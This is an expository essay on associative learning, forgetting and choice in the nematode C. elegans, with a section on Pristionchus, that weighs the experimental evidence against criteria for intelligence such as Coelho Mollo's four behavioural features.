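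Fruit fly larvae show why that control is needed. *Cognitive limits of larval Drosophila* found no evidence of second-order conditioning in these larvae, which have many more neurons than the worm. Larvae liked a new smell better if it had been paired with a smell they had earlier met with sugar, but so did larvae that had never learned to link the earlier smell with sugar.

Cohen and Rabinowitch's result is hard to reconcile with the view that training only adjusts inborn reactions. Worms are naturally attracted to diacetyl, but after a quarter of an hour it could serve as a punishment. The worm detects the acid, diacetyl and isoamyl alcohol mainly with three different types of sensory neuron, so it must combine their signals somewhere, although its behaviour alone does not show where.

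### Bridging a gap in time

In most of these experiments the two stimuli overlap, but in trace conditioning the first ends before the second begins, so the animal has to keep some trace of the first. Researchers long thought this required a structure like the mammalian hippocampus.

In *C. elegans Can Learn To Associate a Temporally Precise Delivery*, Lee and Horvitz (2021) paired a neutral smell with short-wavelength light, which harms worms and makes them back away. The worms learned to back away from the smell. The order and timing of the two stimuli were critical, as expected if the smell acts as a warning. Worms also learned when there was a gap between the smell and the light. The memory faded within minutes.

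*Trace conditioning*, a 2026 review of such work in invertebrates by Rivi, Ponkshe and colleagues, reports that the worm can bridge a gap of seconds between two stimuli. Rivi and colleagues distinguish two ways an animal might do this. It could have a sensory trace of the first stimulus that fades, or it could hold on to that stimulus by something like attention. If it uses attention, a distraction during the gap should disrupt learning. Puffs of air do disrupt it in fruit flies, but the review describes no such test on the worm.

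A fading trace is enough to explain what the worm does. Some activity or chemical change in a neuron need only last a few seconds longer than the smell, much as the worm may retain a trace of which side a smell was on while it reverses. The worms learned less when experimenters lengthened the interval between 1-propanol and acid, which also fits a fading trace. Lee and Horvitz mention that people seem to need awareness of the connection between two stimuli for trace conditioning, though not for ordinary conditioning. This is not a good reason to infer awareness in the worm, because a process that requires awareness in one species may depend on something much simpler in another.

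### New associations or stronger reflexes?

The weaker version of Tye's claim describes what psychologists call alpha conditioning, in which training strengthens a response that a stimulus already produced and creates no new connection. A worm that slightly disliked a touch before training and strongly disliked it afterwards might not have learned what the touch predicts.

Nigrini, Amici and Llorente (2026) found just this, according to the University of Girona's *Learning in the smallest of minds*. They were looking for conditioned inhibition, in which an animal learns that one stimulus means another will not come. A child learns something similar on learning that a radio report of snow means no school. Among invertebrates, there is robust evidence of conditioned inhibition only in honeybees and a few slugs and snails.

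Nigrini and colleagues trained 12 worms and left another 12 untrained. The stimuli were SDS, a detergent that worms avoid, and a light touch from a fine fibre. The researchers varied which stimulus served as the signal, how strong it was, and whether it reached the head or the tail. They tested the worms before training, straight afterwards and three hours later. The trained worms' behaviour changed, most strongly at first. The change matched the direction of movement that the training had encouraged, and did not depend on which signal predicted the absence of the other stimulus. The researchers concluded that the worms' existing responses had grown stronger and that this was enough to explain the result.

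The study is careful and makes good use of Morgan's canon, but it is small. With a dozen trained worms, a modest ability could go unnoticed, and the untrained group does not show what the same stimuli would have done without the pairing. The university's summary goes further and suggests that true conditioned inhibition needs a much more elaborate nervous system, which one negative result in one procedure cannot establish.

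Alpha conditioning doesn't explain everything else the worm learns either. The smell Lee and Horvitz used was neutral before training, so there was no retreat from it to strengthen. Other researchers have exposed worms to a vibration, which makes them back away, followed two seconds later by blue light, which makes them go forward. After five pairings, the worms spent much more time standing still, which neither stimulus normally makes them do, and they did not back away more strongly from the vibration. In Amano and Maruyama's experiment, the worms reversed their response to 1-propanol.

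Some, but not all, of the worm's apparent learning is alpha conditioning, in which training strengthens an existing reflex. Each training procedure therefore needs its own control for this effect.

### The T-maze

Success in a maze is one of the worm's cleverest-sounding feats. In *Caenorhabditis elegans learning in a structured maze is a multisensory behavior*, Gourgou, Adiga and colleagues (2021) put single worms at the foot of a T-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm. They then moved each worm that found the food to a clean maze without food. A worm that had learned nothing should have gone left or right equally often.

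*Modelling learning in Caenorhabditis elegans chemosensory and locomotive circuitry for T-maze navigation*, a later paper by Sakelaris, Li and colleagues from the same research group, reports that about 79% of 874 worms found the food and that about 75% of the 239 worms scored in the second maze went to the arm on the same side. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* gives the second figure as 71%. Even at 71%, the result is more than six standard deviations from an even split, so luck is not a serious explanation.

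Habit is a better explanation, though a control experiment counts against it. Only worms that had found the food went on to the second maze, so a worm that always turned left would find food on the left and then turn left again without having learned anything. But worms that went through the same procedure without food split evenly in the second maze. Gourgou and colleagues also ruled out stray smells in the laboratory and the earth's magnetic field. The memory lasted less than five minutes.

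Al‐Asmar and Pérez‐Escudero (2022), in *How many neurons does it take to tell left from right?*, explain why this finding is surprising. To use the knowledge that food was on the left, an animal would normally have to recognise the junction and know which way it was facing on arrival. The worm is blind and would have great difficulty telling that it was in a maze. They think this is probably the first time anyone has seen a moving organism without sight or hearing remember where food was and use the memory in a new, unmarked place.

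In the explanation they favour, the worms seem to acquire a slight bias towards one side and keep it throughout the second trial. A worm that drifts left meets the left wall of the stem and follows it into the left arm, without choosing a direction at the junction. The corridors are only a millimetre wide, about the length of the worm, so it does not have to drift far to reach a wall.

Sakelaris and colleagues built a model of how such a bias could arise. It contains a neuron that smells food, motor neurons for the two sides of the body, and a component called Γ (gamma), which tracks which way the worm's path is curving. The strength of the bias, ζ (zeta), changes according to

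(1/*k*) × *d*ζ/*dt* = −*r*ζ + *g* × *V*<sub>Γ</sub> × *V*<sub>AWA</sub>

Here *V*<sub>Γ</sub> is the activity of Γ, *V*<sub>AWA</sub> is the activity of the smell neuron, and *k*, *r* and *g* are constants. The product of the two activities pushes ζ toward whichever side the worm is bending to when the smell gets stronger. The term −*r*ζ makes the bias fade. Once the worm has found the food, ζ shifts the resting level of Γ, which then biases the motor neurons toward one side even without the smell. Simulated worms with this circuit found the food, learned and moved around the maze much as real ones did. However, Γ stands for a neuron or group of neurons that nobody has identified, so the model shows that a simple circuit could produce this behavior but leaves open whether the worm has one.

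A crawling worm lies on its side, so it turns left or right by bending towards its belly or its back. If it learns to bend towards its belly and then rolls over, that bias should take it to the wrong arm. But about half of the real worms flipped over between the two mazes and still reached the correct side, which the model cannot account for. Al‐Asmar and Pérez‐Escudero infer that the worm can somehow detect which side it is lying on and correct for it. This would fit Gourgou and colleagues' finding that the worm needs its sense of body position to learn the maze.

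*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* offers a more generous interpretation, that the worm holds a plan of action in working memory, the short-term store people use to keep a phone number in mind. As support, it reports that 75% of the successful worms also repeated their earlier choice between crawling on the floor and crawling on the wall. But small changes in how a worm moves could make it repeat both choices without a plan. Testing the worms on an open plate would help, because a worm with a constant bias should curve towards the trained side there too, while a worm that had learned what to do at a junction should not.

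For now, the turning bias is the better explanation of the worm's route, though the flipped worms remain an unsolved problem. Acquiring the bias would still be learning, and quick learning, since one meal is enough. Al‐Asmar and Pérez‐Escudero suggest that the bias may help a worm that keeps straying over the edge of a patch of food, because the food stays on the same side for a few minutes. They also say it may be a by-product of other learning, with no use in nature.

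### Forgetting one smell and keeping another

Most of the worm's memories fade within a day, but those formed very early in life can be permanent. According to The Scientist, researchers at Rockefeller University found that worms exposed to harmful bacteria early in life avoid the smell of those bacteria for as long as they live, while worms exposed later avoid it only for a while.

| What the worm learned | How long it remembered | Source |
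|---|---|---|
| Side of a maze with food, after one trial | less than 5 minutes | Al‐Asmar and Pérez‐Escudero |
| Neutral smell with harmful light | minutes | Lee and Horvitz |
| Diacetyl with acid, one session of 15 minutes | at least 4 hours, gone by 18 | Cohen and Rabinowitch |
| 1-propanol with acid, without breaks and with breaks | 3 hours and 24 hours | Sasakura and colleagues |
| Butanone with hunger, in spaced sessions | up to 24 hours | *Sleep is required to consolidate odor memory and remodel olfactory synapses* |
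| Smell of harmful bacteria, early in life | for life | The Scientist |

Several experiments suggest that the worm actively removes its short memories rather than just letting them wear out. Cohen and Rabinowitch tested eight mutant strains 18 hours after training, when normal worms had forgotten everything, and four of the strains still remembered. Since breaking a gene made the memory last longer in those four strains, the affected genes probably help to end it in normal worms.

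Landschaft-Berliner, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) found in *Cold and lithium delay forgetting of olfactory memories in Caenorhabditis elegans* that cold can delay forgetting. Worms on ice remembered a smell for up to 16 hours and forgot it quickly once they had warmed up, according to The Scientist's *Icing Worms to Prolong Memory*. But worms raised at 15°C forgot the smell even on ice, unless they had first spent two hours at 20°C. Cold slows most chemical reactions, but the ice was equally cold for both groups, so the difference must lie in how the worms regulate forgetting.

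ScholarPeer's *A Worm Peptide Picks Which Smell Memory to Erase* (2026) describes how Takeshi Ishihara's group at Kyushu University traced one such process from cell to cell. The group exposed worms to the smell of diacetyl without food until they stopped approaching the smell. Normal worms are attracted to it again after about four hours back on food. The neuron that detects diacetyl responds less to the smell after training, and its response recovers during those four hours, so the memory lies at least partly in that neuron.

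The group already knew that a neighbouring smell neuron sends a signal that causes the recovery. To find the signal, they disabled, one at a time, nine genes for peptides, or small proteins, that are active in that neuron. Disabling eight of them made no difference, but worms without the ninth, which makes a peptide called NLP-47, still ignored diacetyl after four hours. So did worms without the receptor for NLP-47. Worms lacking both the peptide and the receptor were no worse than worms lacking one, as expected if the peptide works through that receptor. The signal passes from the neighbouring neuron to a relay neuron and then to the neuron that holds the memory. When the researchers used light to silence the signalling neurons during the rest on food, the worms did not forget. Silencing them during training had no such effect, so the neurons are needed for forgetting but not for learning.

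The group then trained worms on diacetyl and isoamyl alcohol together. Worms without the pathway forgot isoamyl alcohol at the usual time but kept ignoring diacetyl. The worm therefore controls at least some of its memories separately.

Still, "picks" in the headline is too strong, because nothing in these results suggests that the worm compares two memories and discards the less useful one. A pathway can act on one memory and spare another without any such comparison, just as a key fits only one lock. The worm may have evolved so that returning to food cancels what it learned while hungry, which would make sense for an animal whose food comes and goes.

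The worm can also hold conflicting memories. *Neural Flexibility*, in Neuroscience News, describes an experiment in which researchers trained male worms using a smell paired with both starvation and mates. The males approached the smell afterwards, but they had kept a separate memory of each experience. The same peptide carried both memories by acting on different neurons.

### Failures, gaps and thin evidence

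The worm can learn about many things, but it learns only a few ways of responding to them. Ardiel and Rankin's 2010 review, *An elegant mind*, lists smells, tastes, temperatures and oxygen levels that the worm can learn to associate with food, its absence or harmful chemicals. In nearly every experiment, the worm ends up approaching, avoiding, backing away from or ignoring the stimulus. Only the maze and the vibration followed by light produce a different behaviour, either a lean to one side or a pause.

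Conditioned inhibition is the clearest failure so far, and a provisional one. Blocking is weaker than in rodents and may work differently.

None of the experiments described here tests whether a worm that has mastered one problem solves the next one of the same kind faster. Evidence of that would matter more to most definitions of intelligence than evidence that the worm can learn about another smell or salt. The experiments also leave open whether the worm learns what a cue predicts or only how to respond to it. Psychologists test this in rats by teaching them that a signal means food, then making the food sickening when the signal is absent. A rat that has learned what the signal predicts loses interest in it straight away, while one that has only acquired a habit keeps responding. A worm that passed such a test would be very hard to describe as a stimulus-response system, even in the weaker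 sense.

There is also less evidence for the more impressive kinds of learning. Many laboratories have shown that worms associate smells with food, hunger or acid. The evidence for blocking comes from one laboratory in Toronto, the evidence for second-order conditioning comes from one in Jerusalem, and Lee and Horvitz's account of trace conditioning is a conference abstract without figures. The maze result has slightly more support. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes a different version, with five training trials and five tests, in which normal worms also favoured the side where food had been. Mutants low in dopamine behaved normally during training but chose that side significantly less often afterwards. In *A maze platform for the assessment of Caenorhabditis elegans behavior and learning*, Gourgou and Hsu (2021) warn that their own maze makes it hard to tell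 a failure to learn from a failure to recall.

An average also doesn't show how learning varied among the worms. Merritt and colleagues counted between 20 and 400 worms on each plate and treated the plate as the unit of analysis. Suppose 100 worms each reach one of the two spots, 80 of them choose the smell, and the index is 0.6. After training, 50 go to each spot and the index is 0. It would be 0 whether every worm had become indifferent or 30 of the 80 had turned completely against the smell while the other 50 had learned nothing.

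Testing worms one at a time, as in the maze, does not fully solve this problem, because each worm chooses only once and a guess is right half the time. If half the worms had learned the correct side perfectly and the other half were guessing, 75% would have gone the right way.

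## How the worm chooses between options

Learning to avoid butanone doesn't necessarily involve choice, because the worm may only have replaced one fixed response with another. A worm would show choice more clearly if it responded differently to the same stimulus the second time because it was hungrier, had since found better food, or had another option nearby.

The effect of other available options is the hardest to explain as a reflex. Hunger and experience can strengthen or weaken a reflex, but an animal whose response to one food depends on another food has to combine information about both to produce a single movement.

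Biologists often define decision-making more loosely than this. Haley, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study of C. elegans* that the term often means selecting one course of action from several, and that people have applied it to everything from single cells moving along a gradient to human politics. By that definition, *E. coli* decides when to tumble, so the word "decision" in a paper's title is not evidence that the worm does more than a bacterium.

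### Accepting and rejecting food

Biologists who study foraging distinguish stay–switch decisions, about when to leave food that is running low, from accept–reject decisions, about whether to take a newly found item or look for a better one. They had often described stay–switch decisions in the worm, but Haley and colleagues were apparently the first to report that it also makes accept–reject decisions.

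Researchers filmed 50 worms for an hour each in arenas 30 mm across, with 19 small patches of bacteria about 20 times more dilute than the food the worms had grown up on. The average worm made 8.4 visits to 5.3 different patches. Visits of less than two minutes tended to come early and longer ones later. For about the first ten minutes, the worms were on food roughly as often as chance would predict.

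The worms at first left patches of thin food even though they had detected it. They slowed down at the edge of a patch whether they then stayed or left, and they averaged 52 micrometres a second on the patches, compared with 198 between patches.

Haley and colleagues then tested 443 worms on 12 densities of bacteria, from none up to the density of the worms' usual food. When the patches were denser, the worms settled down to eat sooner and after visiting fewer patches. In a statistical model of the results, a worm's chance of settling down to eat at a patch depended on the density of that patch, the density of patches it had recently visited and eaten from, and how well fed it was. The model's predictions held up in worms that had gone without food, in arenas with patches of several densities, and in mutants with damaged senses.

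The worm's response to a patch therefore depends on its internal state and its recent experience. Other options influence it less directly. Worms explored first even when the arena held only one patch, so they can't have been comparing it with others on the plate. They may have been comparing it with the rich food they had come from.

A simple rule could produce this pattern. Suppose a worm accepts any patch denser than some threshold, which starts at 200, the density of its old food, and halves every five minutes as the memory fades or hunger grows. The worm will reject a patch of density 50 for the first 10 minutes and a patch of density 10 for the first 22, then accept them. These numbers are invented, but the rule reproduces the main result without the worm calculating where better food might be. The rule is still more complex than the worm's retreat from a touch, because it compares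 food against a standard that experience can change.

The short visits could also be early stay–switch decisions, because the worms slowed down on entering patches they soon left and so did not obviously reject them at the edge. This affects what we call the behaviour more than what the worm can do, since either way it treats the same food differently at different times.

### Food that takes more work

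Some people would rather get one dollar for doing nothing than five dollars for repeatedly squeezing a stiff handgrip. Economists say such people discount the larger reward because of the effort. Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025) looked for similar behavior in the worm in *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*.

Researchers used an antibiotic to make bacteria grow into long filaments. Worms swallow by pumping the throat, and they pumped at about the same rate on elongated and normal bacteria. But worms raised on elongated bacteria stored less fat, so they apparently got less food from each pump. The two foods did not differ measurably in protein, carbohydrate or fat. The elongated bacteria did not seem to smell worse either. When the patches contained a chemical that paralysed worms on arrival, about as many worms ended up at one food as at the other.

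Without the paralysing chemical, worms could try both foods. Millet and colleagues put one food at each end of a T-maze and counted the worms on each after an hour. A positive index means more worms were on the normal bacteria.

| Density of normal bacteria | Density of elongated bacteria | Preference index | Plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 137 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.03 (not significantly different from zero) | 106 |
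| 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.17 | 73 |

The preferences are slight. An index of 0.10 means about 55 worms on the normal food for every 45 on the elongated food. But the worms can be made indifferent by adjusting the densities, and that gives a measure of how far they devalue the harder food:

discount factor = 1.0 / 1.5 = 2/3

If elongated bacteria are worth two-thirds as much as normal ones, worms should also be indifferent at other densities in the same ratio. Millet and colleagues tested two more pairs of densities in that ratio, on 120 and 132 plates, and found no significant preference in either. A similar number of plates had been enough to detect an index of 0.10, so these results are stronger evidence of indifference than null results often are.

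Worms can produce these results without comparing the foods. Millet and colleagues found that worms left elongated food more often than normal food. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that worms stay 10 minutes on normal food and 8 on elongated food, and are equally likely to reach either patch next. They will spend 10/18 of their feeding time on normal food, which gives an index of 0.11. Each worm follows a rule about the patch it is on, and the preference appears when the time spent on each food is added up.

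"Effort" may also be the wrong word. When a rat climbs a barrier to reach extra food, the climbing is separate from the food itself. The worms worked equally hard per minute on both foods and got less from the elongated one, so they may leave because too little food is coming in. Millet and colleagues define effort as the muscular work needed to swallow a given amount. At a constant pumping rate, this rises exactly as intake falls, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of effort from the effect of low intake.

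The researchers found only a weak parallel between the role of dopamine in worms and in rodents. Of five mutant strains with altered dopamine signalling, only one, which lacks a particular dopamine receptor, differed significantly from normal worms. The four that did not included a strain with a defect in making dopamine.

### Biting to eat and biting to drive off

*Pristionchus pacificus* is another small nematode that lives in rotting fruit and stems. Like *C. elegans*, it eats bacteria, but it also has teeth and preys on other nematodes. It kills *C. elegans* larvae fairly efficiently. According to *Fear conditioning in invertebrates*, it bites adults as often as larvae but fails to kill them, which looks like wasted effort.

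Kathleen Quach and Sreekanth Chalasani proposed in 2022 that many of these bites are meant to defend a supply of bacteria, rather than being failed attempts at a meal. A bitten adult leaves, and *Pristionchus* keeps the bacteria. According to Big Think's description of their results, *Pristionchus* kills and eats larvae but defends territory against adults, and changes its strategy with the supply of bacteria and the type of prey. Quach called the defence "goal-directed" in the Salk Institute's *Tiny worms make complex decisions, too*. The researchers did not yet know which of these calculations are hard-wired and which are flexible.

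*Predatory aggression evolved through adaptations to noradrenergic circuits* (Eren, Böger and colleagues, 2026) added evidence that *Pristionchus* bites for reasons besides eating. The researchers tracked the worm's speed, feeding movements and head swings, and used machine learning to sort the recordings into six states, including searching for prey, biting and feeding on prey. When *Pristionchus* had both larvae and bacteria, it spent about as much time biting as when it had only larvae. But it spent less time feeding on the larvae, and a smaller share of its bites led to feeding.

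Eren and colleagues regard the bites without a meal as aggression. Their comparison of the two conditions doesn't quite show this, because an animal that bites whatever its nose touches and eats only when hungry would produce the same figures. The dependence on prey type and bacterial supply is better evidence for defence, since driving a rival away is useful only if there is food to protect. It would help to know whether *Pristionchus* stops biting adults when its bites no longer make them leave, as it should if the biting depends on its result and is not a reflex.

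Two chemicals influence the switch into biting. Octopamine, a relative of noradrenaline, promotes the aggressive state, and tyramine opposes it. Mutants that cannot make octopamine spent less time biting, but mutants that lack both chemicals bit as much as normal animals. Adding tyramine made normal animals passive. These results come from *Pristionchus*, and *C. elegans* has no predatory biting, but they show that a very small nervous system can use one movement for two purposes.

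### Unpleasant events that add up

A brief event can change the worm's behaviour for much longer than the event lasts. When Tee, Young and colleagues gave feeding worms a five-second electric stimulus, the worms crawled two to three times as fast for more than a minute. Baskoylu, Kundra and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing a behavioral state*, found that the effects of repeated unpleasant events also build up over minutes, producing a lasting state that varies in strength and includes several changes in behaviour.

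To do this, the worm needs neurons that work as integrators. The Brain Research Foundation's *How the Nervous System Constructs Internal Models of the External World* describes an integrator as a circuit whose activity changes for a sustained period after a brief input. Most integrators leak, so that old inputs gradually lose their influence:

new level = fraction kept × old level + new input

Suppose an unpleasant event happens once a minute and adds 1 to a neuron's activity. A slow neuron, which keeps 80% of its activity from one minute to the next, reaches about 3.4 after five events. A fast neuron, which keeps only 10%, reaches about 1.1, hardly more than after one event. The slow neuron's activity therefore reflects how much has happened over the last few minutes, while the fast neuron's reflects little except the latest event.

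Baskoylu and colleagues recorded activity across the worm's brain and found a set of neurons that integrate unpleasant stimuli over different times, from seconds to minutes. When they interfered with these neurons, they found that different ones control different features of the worm's state, such as how fast it crawls and how strongly it responds to the next unpleasant stimulus. The neurons work in parallel, sustain their activity by different mechanisms and signal with different transmitters. The state consists of several separate changes that usually happen together, so an observer might mistake it for a single mood.

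Researchers have traced a similar process to a pair of neurons called AWB. In *Calcium dynamics regulating the timing of decision-making in C. elegans*, Tanimoto and colleagues (2017) studied worms escaping from a repulsive smell. The worms appear to accumulate sensory evidence before they stop turning and move off in a straight line. The activity of the AWB neurons fits a leaky integrator, but the activity of the ASH neurons, which also detect the smell, does not.

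In Tanimoto and colleagues' experiment, the accumulated evidence affects one particular choice, whether to run now or keep turning. The state that Baskoylu and colleagues describe instead changes how the worm will respond to whatever comes next. Because it does not select one option from several, it is better described as an influence on later choices than as a choice.

### Inconsistent preferences

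Economists have a strict test of whether choices reflect stable values, called transitivity. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should also prefer tea to juice. If she prefers juice to tea, her preferences run in a circle, and no ranking of the drinks can describe them. A waiter could keep charging her a penny to swap her drink for one she prefers until she ran out of money.

In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) tested whether worms' preferences form circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They gave groups of 100 to 200 worms a choice between two options at a time. The 28 options were mostly different doses of seven attractive smells and salts, and the researchers tested all 378 pairs, using 5,670 plates. The worms were mostly consistent. In more than 85% of pairs, they preferred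 the option that attracted them more strongly on its own. Of the 243 sets of three different substances that the researchers could classify with confidence, only 3% formed a full circle.

One circle was very robust. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

A group can have circular preferences even if each of its members is consistent. Suppose a third of the worms rank three smells A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the worms then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To check for this, Iwanir and colleagues retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most now chose diacetyl, so they were not a group with a fixed preference for trimethylthiazole.

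This happened largely because one smell changes how the worm responds to another. With a moderate amount of diacetyl in the air, trimethylthiazole repelled worms that it would otherwise have attracted. Trimethylthiazole in the air had no such effect on their attraction to diacetyl.

Iwanir and colleagues traced this effect to the AWA neurons, a single pair that detects both smells:

1. They recorded from the worm's chemical-sensing neurons. AWA responded to either smell, but less strongly when the other was already present.
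2. They tested mutants with defective AWA neurons. Trimethylthiazole repelled these worms even without diacetyl, so other neurons must produce a weak repulsion that AWA normally outweighs.
3. They tested mutants without ODR-10, the receptor with which AWA detects diacetyl. These worms stayed attracted to trimethylthiazole when diacetyl was in the air.

Diacetyl, acting through its own receptor, apparently weakens AWA's response to trimethylthiazole until the hidden repulsion outweighs it. This may also explain why the effect occurs in only one direction. AWA also responds less to diacetyl when trimethylthiazole is present, but diacetyl seems to have no comparable hidden repulsion.

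The worms also broke another rule of consistency, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this rule, a diner who chooses soup over salad should not switch to salad on hearing that there is also fish. When worms had a choice of isoamyl alcohol, diacetyl and a blank, about twice as many chose isoamyl alcohol as diacetyl. When Iwanir and colleagues replaced the blank with trimethylthiazole, only about 10% of worms went to it, but about twice as many now chose diacetyl as isoamyl alcohol. Marketers use a similar effect in people when they add an unattractive product to make another look better.

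Cohen, Teichman and colleagues focused on this second rule in a companion study from Tel Aviv, *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* (2019). They too found the worms consistent in most cases. When a third smell did change the worms' preference between two others, it usually acted on a neuron that detected one of them but not the other. If it affected the detection of both equally, or of neither, the preference stayed the same. In one exception, the same neurons detected both smells, but adding butanone still reversed the worms' preference for benzaldehyde over isoamyl alcohol. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the response to benzaldehyde depends more on the neuron that detects butanone than the response to isoamyl alcohol does.

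Their main case involves the two AWC neurons, which detect partly different smells. Both detect benzaldehyde, only one of them detects butanone, and neither is the main detector of pyrazine. Adding butanone turned worms away from benzaldehyde and towards pyrazine. Cohen and colleagues explain this with divisive normalization, in which a neuron's response to one smell shrinks as the total input to that neuron grows:

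response to a smell = strength of that smell / (constant + strength of all smells the neuron detects)

Suppose the constant is 1, benzaldehyde has a strength of 4, and pyrazine has a fixed total value of 1.3. Each of the two AWC neurons responds to benzaldehyde with 4/5 = 0.8, which gives benzaldehyde a total value of 1.6, so the worm chooses it. If butanone is added at strength 5, the neuron that detects butanone responds to benzaldehyde with only 4/10 = 0.4. Benzaldehyde's value falls to 1.2, and the worm chooses pyrazine. Butanone's value is only 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the model behaves as Cohen and colleagues describe.

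They also tested the idea on mutants in which both AWC neurons detect butanone. These worms changed their preference at lower concentrations, as the model predicts. The model also predicted a weak inconsistency involving the other AWC neuron. Cohen and colleagues then looked for it and found it, but only at the highest concentration they tried.

Both teams' explanations rely on uneven interference between smells, but they differ in more than the neurons involved. Cohen and colleagues' model uses divisive normalization, which can weaken an attraction but cannot turn it into repulsion, because dividing one positive number by another always gives a positive number. The model therefore does not by itself explain why trimethylthiazole repels worms when diacetyl is present. Explaining the repulsion requires a second, opposing signal, as Iwanir and colleagues propose.

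"Irrational" is a strong word for the worm's inconsistency. Someone who prefers orange juice to milk may prefer milk just after brushing her teeth, which isn't irrational, because the juice then tastes different. The worm's inconsistency seems to arise in the same way, when it detects the smells. Worms found a mixture of benzaldehyde and butanone more attractive than benzaldehyde alone. This counts against another explanation that Cohen and colleagues considered, that the two smells together might signal something harmful in the wild, which would make the change in preference sensible.

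The worm's inconsistent choices could still be decisions, since people are inconsistent too. But they are evidence against the idea that the worm assigns each smell a fixed value and picks the highest. The resemblance to human shoppers doesn't show that both choose by the same process, because shoppers can clearly see what all three products are, while the worm may not sense all three smells clearly.

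### Decisions or switches between states?

Researchers who study monkeys and people usually say an animal makes a decision when it gathers information, weighs it against its needs and commits to an action. The worm may do this on a small scale, or "decision" may be only a name for the moment when its nervous system switches from one state to another, such as from turning to crawling forward.

The worm's nervous system switches even when there are no options to choose between. *Olfactory combinatorial coding supports risk–reward decision-making in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that in immobilised worms, the neurons that command backward crawling typically switched three or four times in 12 minutes, in many cases spontaneously. Some of the switches in freely moving worms may also happen without a choice between options.

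But a monkey's decision also ends in a switch, when its brain stops gathering evidence and starts a movement. So finding the switch, or the neurons behind it, doesn't show whether an animal is doing more than reacting by reflex. That depends on what information goes into the switch and how long the animal can hold it before acting. The worm does fairly well by this standard. *Working memory by distributed neural oscillators in a simple nervous system* (2025) describes how a foraging worm, before it turns, keeps a trace of what it has sensed and combines it with information about its posture. The trace lies in the linked rhythms of two groups of neurons that command movement. After the evidence has accumulated, one group stops driving movement but continues its rhythm. The worm can therefore keep information after the stimulus ends without immediately acting on it, which a simple reflex doesn't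 allow.

The smell experiments are weaker evidence. Cohen and colleagues point out that a worm's choice in these experiments is defined by where it ends up, although the worm responds to changing concentrations all the way there. They defend the term "choice" because evolution acts on where worms end up, and because human choice may also be a continuous process. Those reasons justify measuring preferences this way, but they don't show that a worm between two smells ever compares them.

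Millet and colleagues' maze could provide a better test. Experimenters could compare how quickly worms leave elongated bacteria when they have recently eaten normal bacteria in the other arm and when both arms hold elongated bacteria. If the worms left equally fast in both cases, each food would have its own leaving rate, and the apparent choice would be a by-product of switching. If they left sooner after eating normal bacteria, the alternative would be influencing their behavior. Haley and colleagues' results suggest that the worms would leave sooner, because the density of food a worm has recently eaten affects whether it accepts the next patch. Their accept–reject study is therefore the best current evidence that the worm decides, even if all it uses is a changing standard for accepting food.

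A harder test would be whether the worm trades off different kinds of things at consistent rates. Experimenters could measure how much extra food makes up for elongated bacteria and how much makes up for a repellent smell, then use those amounts to predict how strong a smell the worm would tolerate to avoid elongated bacteria. If such predictions held across many different choices, the worm would seem to be weighing good and bad things on a single scale. If it instead had separate rules for leaving poor food and avoiding bad smells, there would be no reason to expect the predictions to hold.

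## Judging intelligence by behaviour alone

Nobody yet knows whether a worm with two foods nearby compares them or just follows a separate rule for each. Someone who defines intelligence by behaviour alone doesn't need to know this to judge whether the worm is intelligent, because only what the worm does would count.

In *Intelligent Behaviour* (2022), the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo proposes an account of this kind. He points out that the many definitions of intelligence agree more than people usually notice, since most of them mention at least one of four features and often several. On his account, a system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough:

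- **general**, meaning that it suits a variety of circumstances;
- **flexible**, meaning that it changes in suitable ways when circumstances are new, uncertain or different from before;
- **goal-directed**, meaning that it suits the goals the system plausibly has;
- **adaptive**, meaning that it changes in suitable ways because of what has happened to the system in the past.

Flexibility is easy to confuse with adaptivity. A cook who runs out of butter and uses oil instead is being flexible, but turning the heat down this week after burning the onions last week is adaptive.

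Coelho Mollo compares the four features to symptoms rather than offering them as a strict definition. They help researchers pick out the systems worth calling intelligent, whatever their species or origin. "Often enough" excludes lucky successes, but he gives no number and leaves what counts as enough to be judged case by case. He also excludes systems that do well at only one kind of task, such as recognising objects in different scenes.

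Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, describe intelligent behaviour as adaptive control driven by reducing uncertainty. On their account, it would presumably matter whether a worm that has lost its food is working out where food is likely to be or only responding to a fading signal. It wouldn't matter on Coelho Mollo's account, provided the worm moved in the same way.

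He never discusses the worm, so the verdicts that follow apply his features but are not his own.

### Goals and learning

The worm is clearly goal-directed in Coelho Mollo's sense. It plausibly has the goals of eating, avoiding harm and reproducing, and most of what it does serves one of them. Its behaviour changes when these goals conflict. Hungry worms normally avoid a pheromone that makes worms disperse, but according to *Serotonergic Signaling Governs Caenorhabditis elegans Sensory Response to Conflicting Chemosensory Stimuli*, they stop avoiding it when it is mixed with a strong enough food extract. Hunger often makes animals take more risks to get food, and *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* describes how harmful bacteria in the worm's gut can override this effect.

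Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, found that the worm chooses as if it were maximising economic utility, giving each food a value and taking the one with the highest. But an animal can choose this way without assigning values to anything.

But goal-directedness is an easy criterion to meet. Coelho Mollo himself considers it the most primitive and least specific of the four features, and *E. coli* meets it whenever it swims towards food. Psychologists often use the term more strictly, for an animal that acts because it expects a particular result. The test in which food becomes sickening would help show whether an animal meets this stricter definition, but Coelho Mollo doesn't require it.

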